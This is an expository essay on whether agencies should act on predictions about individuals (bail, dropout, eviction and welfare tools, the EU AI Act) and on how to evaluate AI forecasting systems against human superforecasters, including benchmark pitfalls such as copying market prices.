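People sometimes override an algorithm for reasons other than better prediction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores to guide sentences for serious crimes, and found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. The scores did affect sentences, but judges were lenient with young defendants, who tend to score as high-risk. Youth predicts reoffending, but many people also consider it a reason for mercy. If judges had strictly followed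 the tool, imprisonment would have fallen overall, but young defendants would have received longer sentences. An earlier version of the paper reported that judges used the scores less over time.

Recommendations can also change decisions without improving anyone's forecast. Albright (2024) studied bail in Kentucky, where only some cases came with an algorithmic recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases, apparently because official advice protects a judge from blame if a release goes wrong. Officials may also respond to the same information differently for different people. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants. Adding a risk estimate lowered the probability of prison from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for poor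 ones.

There is little evidence so far that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of many kinds of task, found that on average the combination did worse than the better of the two, with losses concentrated in decision-making tasks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

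*Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomised trial of the PSA to redesign the tool. The researchers had all the information the judges had when they decided, which leaves less room for hidden factors (U) to distort the comparison. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions, where there is no agreed right answer to score decisions against. The experiment therefore measures how far the algorithm shifts decisions, but not whether it improves them.

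### Choosing between a checklist and a complex model

Most risk tools in use are closer to a checklist than to modern machine learning. The only deployed exception Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found was a random forest for parole in Pennsylvania. They report that in simulations, machine learning only sometimes beats older methods of predicting crime, possibly because courts record only a few simple facts about each person. In the Fragile Families Challenge, models given thousands of variables predicted only slightly better than a four-variable regression.

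A court can make its own checklist for predicting failure to appear with select-regress-and-round, a method described in *Psychological AI*. The court chooses a few variables, fits a regression, and rounds the weights so that a person can add them up by hand. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that extra variables can do harm, contrary to the usual advice to use all available data. For example, a defendant's neighbourhood may help a score predict re-arrest, which depends partly on where police patrol, but make it worse at predicting who commits crimes.

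An agency that has to choose could proceed as follows.

1. Compare four options on the same cases: officials deciding as they do now, a checklist with a few variables, the complex model, and officials who see the tool's output. Without the checklist, the complex model gets credit for gains that a sheet of paper could have delivered.
2. Use recent cases from the agency itself, later than any the model learned from. Deal with the hidden outcomes before computing a score. If officials receive cases by rota, compare lenient officials with strict ones, as in New York. If they don't, show the tool's output in randomly chosen cases, as in Dane County.
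3. Give every option the same number of people to detain, visit or help, and count the events among those it leaves out. If officials will see probabilities, check calibration too, which few validation studies of these tools report.
4. Look closely at the cases where the officials and the tool disagree, since a switch would change only those. Keep a record of overrides and their results for each official, because a rule that bans overrides would also stop the few people who are good at them.
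5. Prefer the complex model only if it beats the checklist by more than the margin of error, and by enough to pay for the extra data, the upkeep and the loss of a rule that anyone can check.

Suppose an agency can visit 200 out of 1,000 households, and 100 of the 1,000 will face eviction. The 200 households ranked riskiest by the checklist include 40 of the 100, and the 200 ranked riskiest by the model include 43. A difference of three could easily be luck, so the agency should use the checklist. If a test on 50,000 households gave the same proportions, the model would find 2,150 households facing eviction and the checklist 2,000, a difference very unlikely to be chance. The agency would then have to decide whether finding 150 more households in 10,000 visits is worth the cost of the model, or whether spending the same money on extra visits from the checklist would find as many.

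## Deciding whether to act on predictions about individuals

An agency may have good reason not to act on a model's ranking of people, even if the model ranks them better than staff or a checklist would. Suppose a state issued driving licences to teenagers according to a statistical forecast of who would crash. Crashes might fall at first, but the state would be refusing some careful drivers because of where they live, and nobody could tell them how to qualify. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, use this invented case to argue that many systems already in use are equally hard to defend, and that people accept them mainly out of habit.

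Predictive optimization means using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about them based on that prediction. For example, a college might admit the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades. Applying a fixed test-score cut-off or training a model to copy admissions officers does not count, because neither predicts a future event.

### Seven recurring flaws

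Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible applications, and chose eight that were in use, had serious consequences and were documented well enough to study. The eight include the court software COMPAS and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to help decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. The others predict job performance, school dropout, loan repayment, suicide, medical risk and life-insurance risk. The researchers then looked for evidence of seven flaws in each tool.

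The table gives an example of each flaw. The last column goes beyond their paper and covers the hypothetical case of a tool that predicts its target perfectly wherever it is used.

| Flaw | Example | Would it remain with perfect accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Tutoring won't keep a pupil who is leaving because the family is moving | Yes |
| The target differs from what matters | A health tool predicted medical costs, which are lower for people with poor access to care | Yes |
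| The people differ from those in the training data | In some places that use a bail tool, violent reoffending is over ten times rarer than in its training data | No |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A formula with two variables nearly matched COMPAS | No |
| Errors fall unevenly on different groups | COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often | Partly: there would be no errors, but unequal arrest rates would still lead to unequal treatment |
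| People can't contest the decision | Families could not see or correct faulty scores in the Allegheny tool | Yes: they could still dispute whether the prediction justifies the decision |
| People adapt to the rule | A proposed kidney-allocation score favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, which discouraged looking after them | Partly: the bad incentive would stay |

Better data could therefore fix only some of these flaws. A court could not tell from even a perfect forecast of re-arrest whether a text-message reminder, a drug programme or jail would help the defendant.

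Wang and colleagues report at least partial evidence for all 56 combinations of tool and flaw, but for 34 the evidence is only partial or circumstantial, often because the developer has published little. For example, they cite the Fragile Families Challenge as evidence on the Allegheny tool's accuracy, although the challenge didn't test predictions of maltreatment. They chose the eight tools for their consequences, so the table can't show how common the flaws are among all such systems.

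Wang and colleagues argue that developers should have to justify a predictive tool, rather than critics having to prove that it does harm. This position is easier to defend than the claim that every such tool fails, and a shortage of published evidence strengthens it. The Allegheny developers at first described their tool's accuracy as comparable to a mammogram's, but later found that data leakage had made the estimate too optimistic. The 2023 draft of Wang and colleagues' paper calls predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract of the 2024 journal version says that it fails on its own terms.

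### Weak predictions and scarce help

The best reply to this argument is that somebody has to decide who gets scarce help, and even a weak forecast may do better than a queue. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) makes this case with data from Allegheny County, which can pay the overdue rent of about 100 tenants a month. At present, tenants apply and wait their turn. The researchers trained models on county and state records to predict which tenants facing eviction would need homelessness services within a year.

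| How the county chooses 100 tenants | Number who become homeless within a year |
|---|---|
| At random | 2 |
| Longest wait since an eviction order (close to the present queue) | 3 |
| Most recent earlier spell of homelessness | 15 |
| Best machine-learning models | 20 |

Of every 100 tenants the best models pick, 80 would not become homeless, but the models still find more than six times as many people who will become homeless as the queue does. The errors don't harm those 80 tenants, because the county pays their rent. The models also cover people who never ask for help. About 75 people in a typical month's group went on to become homeless, and about 50 of them had not applied.

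However, most of the gain doesn't require machine learning. Ranking tenants by one fact the county already has, their last contact with homelessness services, raises the number from 3 to 15. The models use about 7,000 variables and add another five.

The benefit also depends on whether paying the rent keeps people housed. Vajiac and colleagues cite a Chicago study in which people who called a helpline when money was available were 76% less likely to become homeless in the next six months than people who called when it had run out. If the aid worked as well in Allegheny, it would prevent about 15 cases of homelessness among the models' 100 tenants, 11 among those chosen by the simple rule and 2 among those in the queue. But the Chicago callers had asked for help, and many of the tenants the models would pick had not. The team was planning a randomised trial to test this.

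The reply therefore answers the objection that social outcomes are hard to predict, at least where a mistake does the person no harm. The agency still has to find out whether the help works, whether it needs a score for each individual, and whether spending the money on more help would do more good.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin has faced all three questions. In 2012 the state launched its Dropout Early Warning System, which gives every pupil in grades 5 to 8 a predicted chance of finishing high school on time and a label of low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compares the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with their later records.

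The scores ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70% of high-risk pupils. But the scores understated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for White pupils. Among pupils who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and the others around 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have reached these White pupils before others with the same chance of graduating, although the state had built the system partly to narrow racial gaps.

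The researchers measured whether the warnings helped by comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk label. A pupil received the label if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a small margin, was below 78.5%. Pupils just either side of that line are nearly identical, so any jump in graduation there is probably due to the label and whatever the school did because of it. The estimated increase in graduation from being labelled high rather than moderate risk was about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12, so the system may have helped a good deal or not at all.

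Trials of similar systems elsewhere have produced modest results. Perdomo and colleagues report that in one trial, covering 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, the system slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no effect on suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that such systems can also reduce course failure.

Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models, one on all the data and one only on facts about the school and district, such as size, budget and average test scores. They compared the 11% of pupils that each model put at greatest risk, the share the state labels high-risk. Of the pupils chosen with all the data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen with only school and district data. An intervention that raises every pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points would produce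 the same number of extra graduates in either group, so the researchers conclude that the individual scores added nothing useful.

That conclusion depends on the help having the same effect on everyone who isn't already nearly certain to graduate. Of every 100 pupils chosen using individual scores, 39 won't graduate on time, compared with 32 of every 100 chosen using school data. If the help instead prevented one dropout in eight, it would prevent about five in the first group and four in the second. The school-based group also had better attendance and test scores, which might make its members easier to help. The study can't show whether this is so, because it has no data on what help schools gave or which pupils benefited most.

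School-level data predict dropout well in Wisconsin because its districts are heavily segregated by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that data on whole schools or districts also make it clearer what to do, since a state can reduce class sizes for a school but not for one pupil. However, targeting help by school gives low priority to a struggling pupil in a strong school.

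Targeting whole areas works less well in some other cases. *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues, 2024) simulated caseworkers going door to door in and around St. Louis to find tenants at risk of eviction. Caseworkers using risk scores for each property reached 8.5% more eviction-prone properties in the same time than those choosing by neighbourhood, and 28% more than those visiting buildings with recent evictions. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) attributes the contrast with results less favourable to individual targeting partly to the cost of outreach, which depends heavily on how risk is spread geographically. It also warns that a city as segregated as St. Louis may not be highly unequal in the mathematical sense. An agency can check this in its own records by measuring how much of the variation in risk lies between areas rather than within them.

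### More accuracy or more visits

Suppose an agency makes 100 home visits and reaches 30 families in need. A better model would raise that to 35 with the same number of visits. The agency could instead keep the old model and pay for 50 more visits, which would reach 10 more families in need. Only 20% of the extra visits would reach a family in need, compared with 30% of the first 100, because the agency has already visited the families the model ranked highest.

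The choice between making extra visits, which would reach 10 more families, and buying the model, which would reach five more, depends on cost. If a visit costs $200, the 50 extra visits cost $10,000, or $1,000 for each additional family. At that rate, reaching five more families is worth $5,000, so the model is worth buying only if it costs less than $5,000 for every 100 visits. Because a model costs about the same however many visits it guides, an agency that makes 100 visits a year should probably decline, while one that makes 10,000 could pay up to $500,000.

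Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, turn this comparison into a general measure, the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = (gain from serving more people) / (gain from predicting better)

In the example, the ratio is 10/5 = 2, so more visits are a better buy than the model unless they cost more than twice as much. The researchers measure gain as the share of people in need the agency finds.

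They first worked out the ratio for an idealised population in which outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves. They compared small steps of equal size, such as serving one more percentage point of the population and raising R² by 0.01. Better prediction helps more when the model explains almost nothing or almost everything, so they call it a "first and last-mile effort". Between those extremes, serving more people helps more in most realistic cases. It does so whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the group in need is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency can't serve more people than that group contains.

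They then tested the idea on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They predicted how long each person would stay unemployed and checked how many of the long-term unemployed an employment office would find using those predictions. The model's R² was 0.15, which is typical for a social outcome. About 150 in every 1,000 cases end in long-term unemployment. If the office can see 100 people out of 1,000, it would find about 42 of those 150 with the model and 15 by lottery. If it can see 250, it would find about 84 with the model. To find three-quarters of the 150, it would need to see roughly 400 people.

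Even this weak model finds almost three times as many people in need as random selection would, which supports the reply to Wang and colleagues. But after that first gain, adding staff would usually help more than improving accuracy. A simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer of the people in need than the full model.

The case for expanding capacity is probably stronger than the ratio suggests, because equal steps in capacity and accuracy may not be equally achievable. In the German simulation, the larger step in accuracy was 0.1 of R². For most of the 484 outcomes that Cantrell and colleagues studied, thousands of models improved on a one-variable formula by far less than that. An agency can usually hire another caseworker, but it may not be able to raise R² by another 0.1 however much it spends.

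The same group later showed that the answer can reverse. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) simulated cash payments to poor households, using data on 4,694 households in Ethiopia. The planner can't observe poverty directly and can spend money either on short surveys of more households, at about $13 each, or on more payments of $100. The simulation started from a typical programme that has surveyed 20% of households and pays 5%.

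If success means the number of households below the poverty line who receive money, this programme already has about the right balance. But that measure treats a household just below the line like a destitute one. Economists often assume instead that a given sum matters more to poorer people, and measure the benefit of a payment b to a household that consumes w as

benefit = [(w + b)^(1−ρ) − w^(1−ρ)] / (1 − ρ)

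where a higher ρ gives more weight to the poorest. For a small payment this is close to b/w^ρ. With ρ = 3, the value the researchers used, the same small payment is worth eight times as much to a household that consumes half as much. Finding the very poorest then matters far more, and the planner should put much of the first money into surveys. The data and the costs are the same in both calculations, so the value of accuracy partly depends on a moral judgement about whom to help first.

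### Penalties, offers of help and exceptions

These calculations assume that flagging the wrong person does no harm. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues state this assumption, and it is reasonable for a home visit or an offer of job advice. It is false if the prediction leads to a penalty, such as landlords turning away the 135 people whom the hypothetical eviction model wrongly flagged.

A practical way to tell whether an intervention is an offer or a penalty is to ask whether someone flagged by mistake would welcome it. A programme's name can be misleading about this. A child-protection investigation may lead to support, but few parents want one, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that families who feel watched may withdraw from community networks that could help them. Labels can also hurt. Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee pupil, said of the state's system for predicting dropouts, "you're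 not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them," in an interview with The Markup.

Offering something to one person can mean refusing it to another. Before their bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed using predicted deaths to reassign hip and knee replacements from patients unlikely to live long enough to benefit. Reassigning surgery from the riskiest 10% would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 patients who would not have died. Wang and colleagues object that for each futile operation avoided, nearly four patients would wait because of a wrong forecast, and that nobody had asked patients whether they would accept this.

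Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, propose a standard for acting on predictions about individuals. A rule that is accurate on average will be wrong for some people, and usually nobody can tell in advance who they are. Under this standard, the decision-maker should consider whether each person might be an exception, taking more care when the possible harm is greater. If the harm is severe, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception and impose the harm only if sufficiently confident that they are not. The decision-maker should weigh how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain its prediction is, and how much harm the decision could do.

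Cen and Raghavan cite as legal precedent *Woodson v. North Carolina*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a state may not make the death penalty automatic for a crime. The sentencing court must first consider the individual and the circumstances. They also point out that an algorithm can repeat the same mistake on a large scale. If one employer underrates an applicant, another may still be impressed, but if many employers use the same software, all of them may turn the applicant down.

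Individual attention doesn't reliably improve predictions. In the study of judges who could override an algorithm, nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by overriding it at random. Someone who cares only about the number of errors could conclude that exceptions do more harm than good. The argument for hearing the person rests instead on dignity, which Cen and Raghavan discuss, and on the difference between harming someone for what they have done and harming them for what people like them tend to do. That argument is strong for decisions about jailing someone or removing a child from their family, but weak for decisions about sending a reminder letter.

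### How a widely used warning tool failed

Epic, one of the largest US health-technology companies, released a tool in 2017 to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis is medical rather than social, but a court or school could easily go through the same steps, which Wang and colleagues describe.

1. Epic sold the tool as ready to use and said that its AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83.
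2. Over the next five years, hundreds of hospitals put it into use.
3. In 2021 a study by Wong and colleagues found an AUC of only 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing.
4. After that study and a series of news reports, Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

The tool was in use for about four years before that result appeared. Any hospital could have run it on its own patients for a few months without sending alarms to staff, and compared the scores with what happened to them. Vajiac and colleagues did this with their homelessness model before any planned use.

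The Epic case came to light because a hospital can usually establish whether a patient had sepsis. People who are wrongly accused may have no similar way to expose the error. In 2013 the Netherlands introduced an algorithm to detect welfare fraud. It led officials to wrongly accuse about 30,000 parents, and some ended up owing hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the decisions rested on incorrect data, and the parents had no effective way to correct the errors. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned over the affair.

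### The law in late 2026

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling (automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone) or from the person's personality traits and characteristics. For example, police may not use AI to label a man a likely burglar solely because of his age, address and debts. They may use it to help assess evidence that connects him to a burglary, because the ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity.

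The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. If a tool estimates the risk of reoffending from more than a profile, for example by also using past crimes, the Act generally treats it as high-risk instead of banning it. The high-risk class also covers many systems for hiring, creditworthiness, public benefits and admission to education. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system.

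The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses like those above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's data-protection law already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them.

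None of these rules requires an agency to show that the help or penalty works, or that its model finds more people than a simple rule would, so a lawful tool can still waste money.

### Alternatives to predicting individuals

The most direct alternative to acting on a prediction is to remove the cause of the problem. Many defendants miss court for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of childcare, which Salganik and Narayanan suggest the state could provide instead of predicting who will not turn up. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which reminders alone reduced missed court dates. In Wisconsin, the five weakest schools graduate about 70% of their pupils on time. Raising them to the state average of 90% would eliminate two-thirds of their dropouts and almost 7% of the state's. By comparison, if the high-risk label raised the graduation rate of pupils who received it by 5 percentage points,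 the state's dropouts would fall by 5% to 6%. No one has proven a way to improve those schools that much, or shown that the label works.

Serving everyone saves the cost of finding out who is in need. Suppose a share b of people need the help, it costs h per person, and assessing somebody costs s. An agency that serves everyone spends h/b for each person in need. An agency that assesses everyone and never makes a mistake spends s/b + h. Serving everyone is cheaper if

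h < s / (1 − b)

If a third of households are poor and a survey costs $13 per household, helping every household is cheaper than surveying them all and helping only the poor ones when the help costs less than $19.50 per household. Errors in real assessments raise this threshold. Making the $100 payments in Ethiopia universal would cost $2.7 billion a year, so some selection is hard to avoid.

An agency that must select people but can't predict their outcomes well can use a partial lottery, in which it sets a minimum standard and chooses at random among those who meet it. Colleges could do this with applicants whose predicted grades are too close to distinguish. A lottery avoids implying that the agency knows more than it does. Comparing winners with losers also shows whether what the agency offers helps people. Wang and colleagues advise against lotteries where equal treatment matters most,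 as in setting bail.

Another option is to prioritise people by broad category. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities put older people, health workers and other groups first instead of ranking everybody by predicted risk of death. Age captured much of the risk. The categories also let officials reward health workers for the danger they had faced. People could understand the rules, argue about them and plan ahead. However, well-organised groups can lobby to be included.

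### Questions to settle before approval

Wang and colleagues offer 27 questions for challenging a system. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) recommends a similar written review of whether the predictive task is legitimate and the data suitable. The following questions cover most of what someone needs to consider when deciding whether to approve a tool. The early ones take little work to answer, and the answers can end the process before anyone builds a model.

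1. What will happen to a person with a high score, and would someone flagged by mistake be glad of it? If not, treat the tool as a penalty and demand much stronger evidence at every later step.
2. Does the action work for people like those the tool would select? If nobody knows, run a trial of the action first. An accurate list of people whom the agency can't help is of little use.
3. Could the agency remove the cause or serve everyone for about the same money?
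4. Does the model predict the outcome that matters, or only something easier to record, such as arrests or spending?
5. How many more people in need would the tool find than one obvious fact, area-level data or a lottery would? Compare the cost of each additional person with the cost of reaching one by adding staff.
6. How well does the tool perform on the agency's own recent cases, overall and for each group of people, when it runs silently? The vendor's figures don't answer this.
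7. Can people see the data about them, correct mistakes and put their case to an official with the power and time to change the decision? Include the cost of this in the budget, because it may cancel the promised savings.
8. Who will switch the tool off, and what result would make them do it? Set a date on which approval lapses unless someone shows that the tool has improved outcomes.

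## Judging AI systems that forecast world events

Governments, companies and investors also need to forecast events that aren't about one person, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates or a ceasefire will hold. These events rarely have thousands of comparable past cases, so a model can't learn to predict them from a table with one row per case, as it can for tenants or defendants. People have usually forecast them by judgement. AI systems built on language models now do this too, and the obvious standard for them is how accurate human forecasters have been.

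### How well people do

Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* how the psychologist Philip Tetlock came to question the value of respected analysts' expertise in the 1980s, after noticing that they disagreed about how the cold war was going. Over nearly two decades Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts and compared them with what happened. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reported that on average the experts did little better than someone who gives every possible outcome the same chance, and worse than simple rules that extend past trends. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with a single idea. Accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

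His later results were more encouraging. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency began a forecasting tournament, and Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, entered thousands of volunteers. The team labeled the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". They mostly kept their lead in later years, which luck alone would not explain, and their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other volunteers' forecasts 100 days ahead. Most of the tournament's questions closed within about a year, so these results don't contradict the earlier finding about five years.

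### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually a general language model inside a program that guides it through research, reasoning and a final estimate. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The system started three more AI agents to read web pages on topics such as air cleaning. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. The system estimated a 7% chance and gave its reasons and 212 sources.

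The reasoning step can be simple. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for AI systems ("bots"), publishes the instructions for its own basic bots. The language model receives a summary of recent news and must write down how much time is left before the outcome is known, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each answer could come about. After a reminder that the world usually changes slowly, the model gives a probability.

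Most successful systems repeat this several times and combine the estimates. If the estimates are pᵢ, their average is p̄ and the outcome is y (1 or 0), then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

Averaging several forecasts gives a lower squared error than the individual forecasts have on average, and the gain equals their variance. If three runs give 60%, 70% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors average 0.097, while the combined forecast of 70% has an error of 0.09. Identical runs would gain nothing, so some builders add a model from another company that tends to make different mistakes. But adding weak forecasters can make the combined forecast worse. On Metaculus in summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots did far worse against professionals than a team of the best ten.

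Many systems then correct the result with a formula fitted to their own past forecasts. In the usual method, Platt scaling, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

If a system's past forecasts were too close to 50%, a is above 1. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses up to May of that year, this correction lowered bots' Brier scores (average squared error) on yes/no questions by 0.016. The synthesis also estimates that a good program around the model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves.

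### ForecastBench

The best-known comparison with superforecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe its design in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Every two weeks it poses 500 yes/no questions about the future. Software generates half of them from databases, for example whether the Philippines will see more riots than usual over the coming months. The other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 30 cents on the dollar implies a chance of about 30%.

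Different forecasters answer different questions, so the organisers adjust each Brier score for question difficulty. In October 2025 the superforecasters' adjusted score was 0.081 and the best language model's was 0.101. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected the two scores to be equal in November 2026, with an uncertainty range of December 2025 to January 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no AI had done before. The high p-values mean that the data are too thin to show a difference, but they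 don't establish that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

The human forecasts in this comparison come from 39 superforecasters who answered once, on 21 July 2024. The AI systems answered later questions, so the result depends heavily on the adjustment for question difficulty. The Institute says this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

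Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives the problem more weight. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. It objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss and revise them. It also points out that teams beat individuals in the original project's randomised trial. The point about teams is strong. ForecastBench uses the median of the human forecasts, which cancels some individual errors but doesn't replace discussion between people who know different things.

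### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus has compared bots with its professional forecasters, the Pros, on new questions in six seasons. In spring 2026, ten Pros and the bots answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. It chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, then compared their combined forecasts with those of the Pros.

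On a yes/no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of the probability the bots gave to what happened, divided by the probability the Pros gave to it. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column below gives an example for each score.

| Season | Bots' score | Bots' probability where the Pros gave 60% to the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
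| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer figure, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), has a p-value of 0.935, so the season gives no evidence that the Pros were ahead. Metaculus lists no such comparison for the second half of 2025, so nobody can date the improvement closely. Earlier descriptions of the Pros' lead, including Good Judgment's remark in July 2026 that they won "by a large margin", are out of date because they predate the spring results, which Metaculus published in September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

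A season of about 100 questions is too short to detect small differences reliably. The margin of error in spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros could have been ahead by about the difference between a 60% forecast and a 57% forecast. Halving that margin would take around 400 questions. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

Bots have had more striking results in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, and that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, partway through the summer Cup on 20 August. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. Rankings in the Cup also depend heavily on how many questions people answer. In summer 2025 a basic Metaculus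 bot came 37th of 551 people, but only 51 of them had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot came 37th among those too.

### Copying the market price

ForecastBench gives competitors the market price for each market question from ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between those prices and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, a leading model. A model can score well by copying accurate prices, but its forecasts then give users no information beyond those prices.

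The pseudonymous analysis *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measured how much of the scores this could explain. ForecastBench had run its own basic models with and without the price. On its published scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

| Forecaster, market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
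| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying the market price given in the prompt. Dominus's harsher headline finding is that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for multiple tests. But that comparison uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the one in the prompt, so an entry could do worse than the later price and still improve on the earlier one.

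Cassi's system and the superforecasters each beat the market if tested alone. Dominus defends testing them alone because other people had named both beforehand. This argument is sound for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the Institute had named because it was at the top of the same leaderboard.

The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and some of their written explanations refer to them. The important measure is how much a forecaster improves on the market price. On the 57 market questions that have resolved since 2024, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083, which is 17% better than the 0.100 for the price on the due date.

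Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. According to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on trackers of market prices. Such a system, however accurate, has no value on those questions for a user who can read the price for free.

### Question sets that flatter forecasters

Many market questions are nearly settled when a forecaster sees them. Dominus found that half of those on ForecastBench had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Good Judgment complains that others, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, only require a database lookup. Decision-makers tend to ask about new situations with little data, and a high score on easy questions doesn't show how well a system would handle them.

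Scoring can also reward gambling when many questions depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster in 2023 who must predict American politics in 2025 and thinks either side is equally likely to win the election. An honest forecaster would hedge every answer. One who picks a winner and bases every answer on that guess has an even chance of a very high score. If hundreds of systems enter, some near the top may have got there this way.

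Good Judgment's own evidence has a related weakness. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that its forecasters scored 0.086 on 16 races and the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.101 (lower is better), with undecided Alaska counted as a Democratic win. The superforecasters had been more confident than Polymarket that the Democrats would win Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, and the Democrats won all four. Because national politics moves such races together, these four results are closer to one success than to four.

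### Backtests that leak the future

The safest test is to have the system forecast events that haven't happened yet, but the results take months. Researchers often use a backtest instead, in which the system forecasts past events as if from an earlier date. Backtests are prone to forms of data leakage that don't arise with ordinary tables of data.

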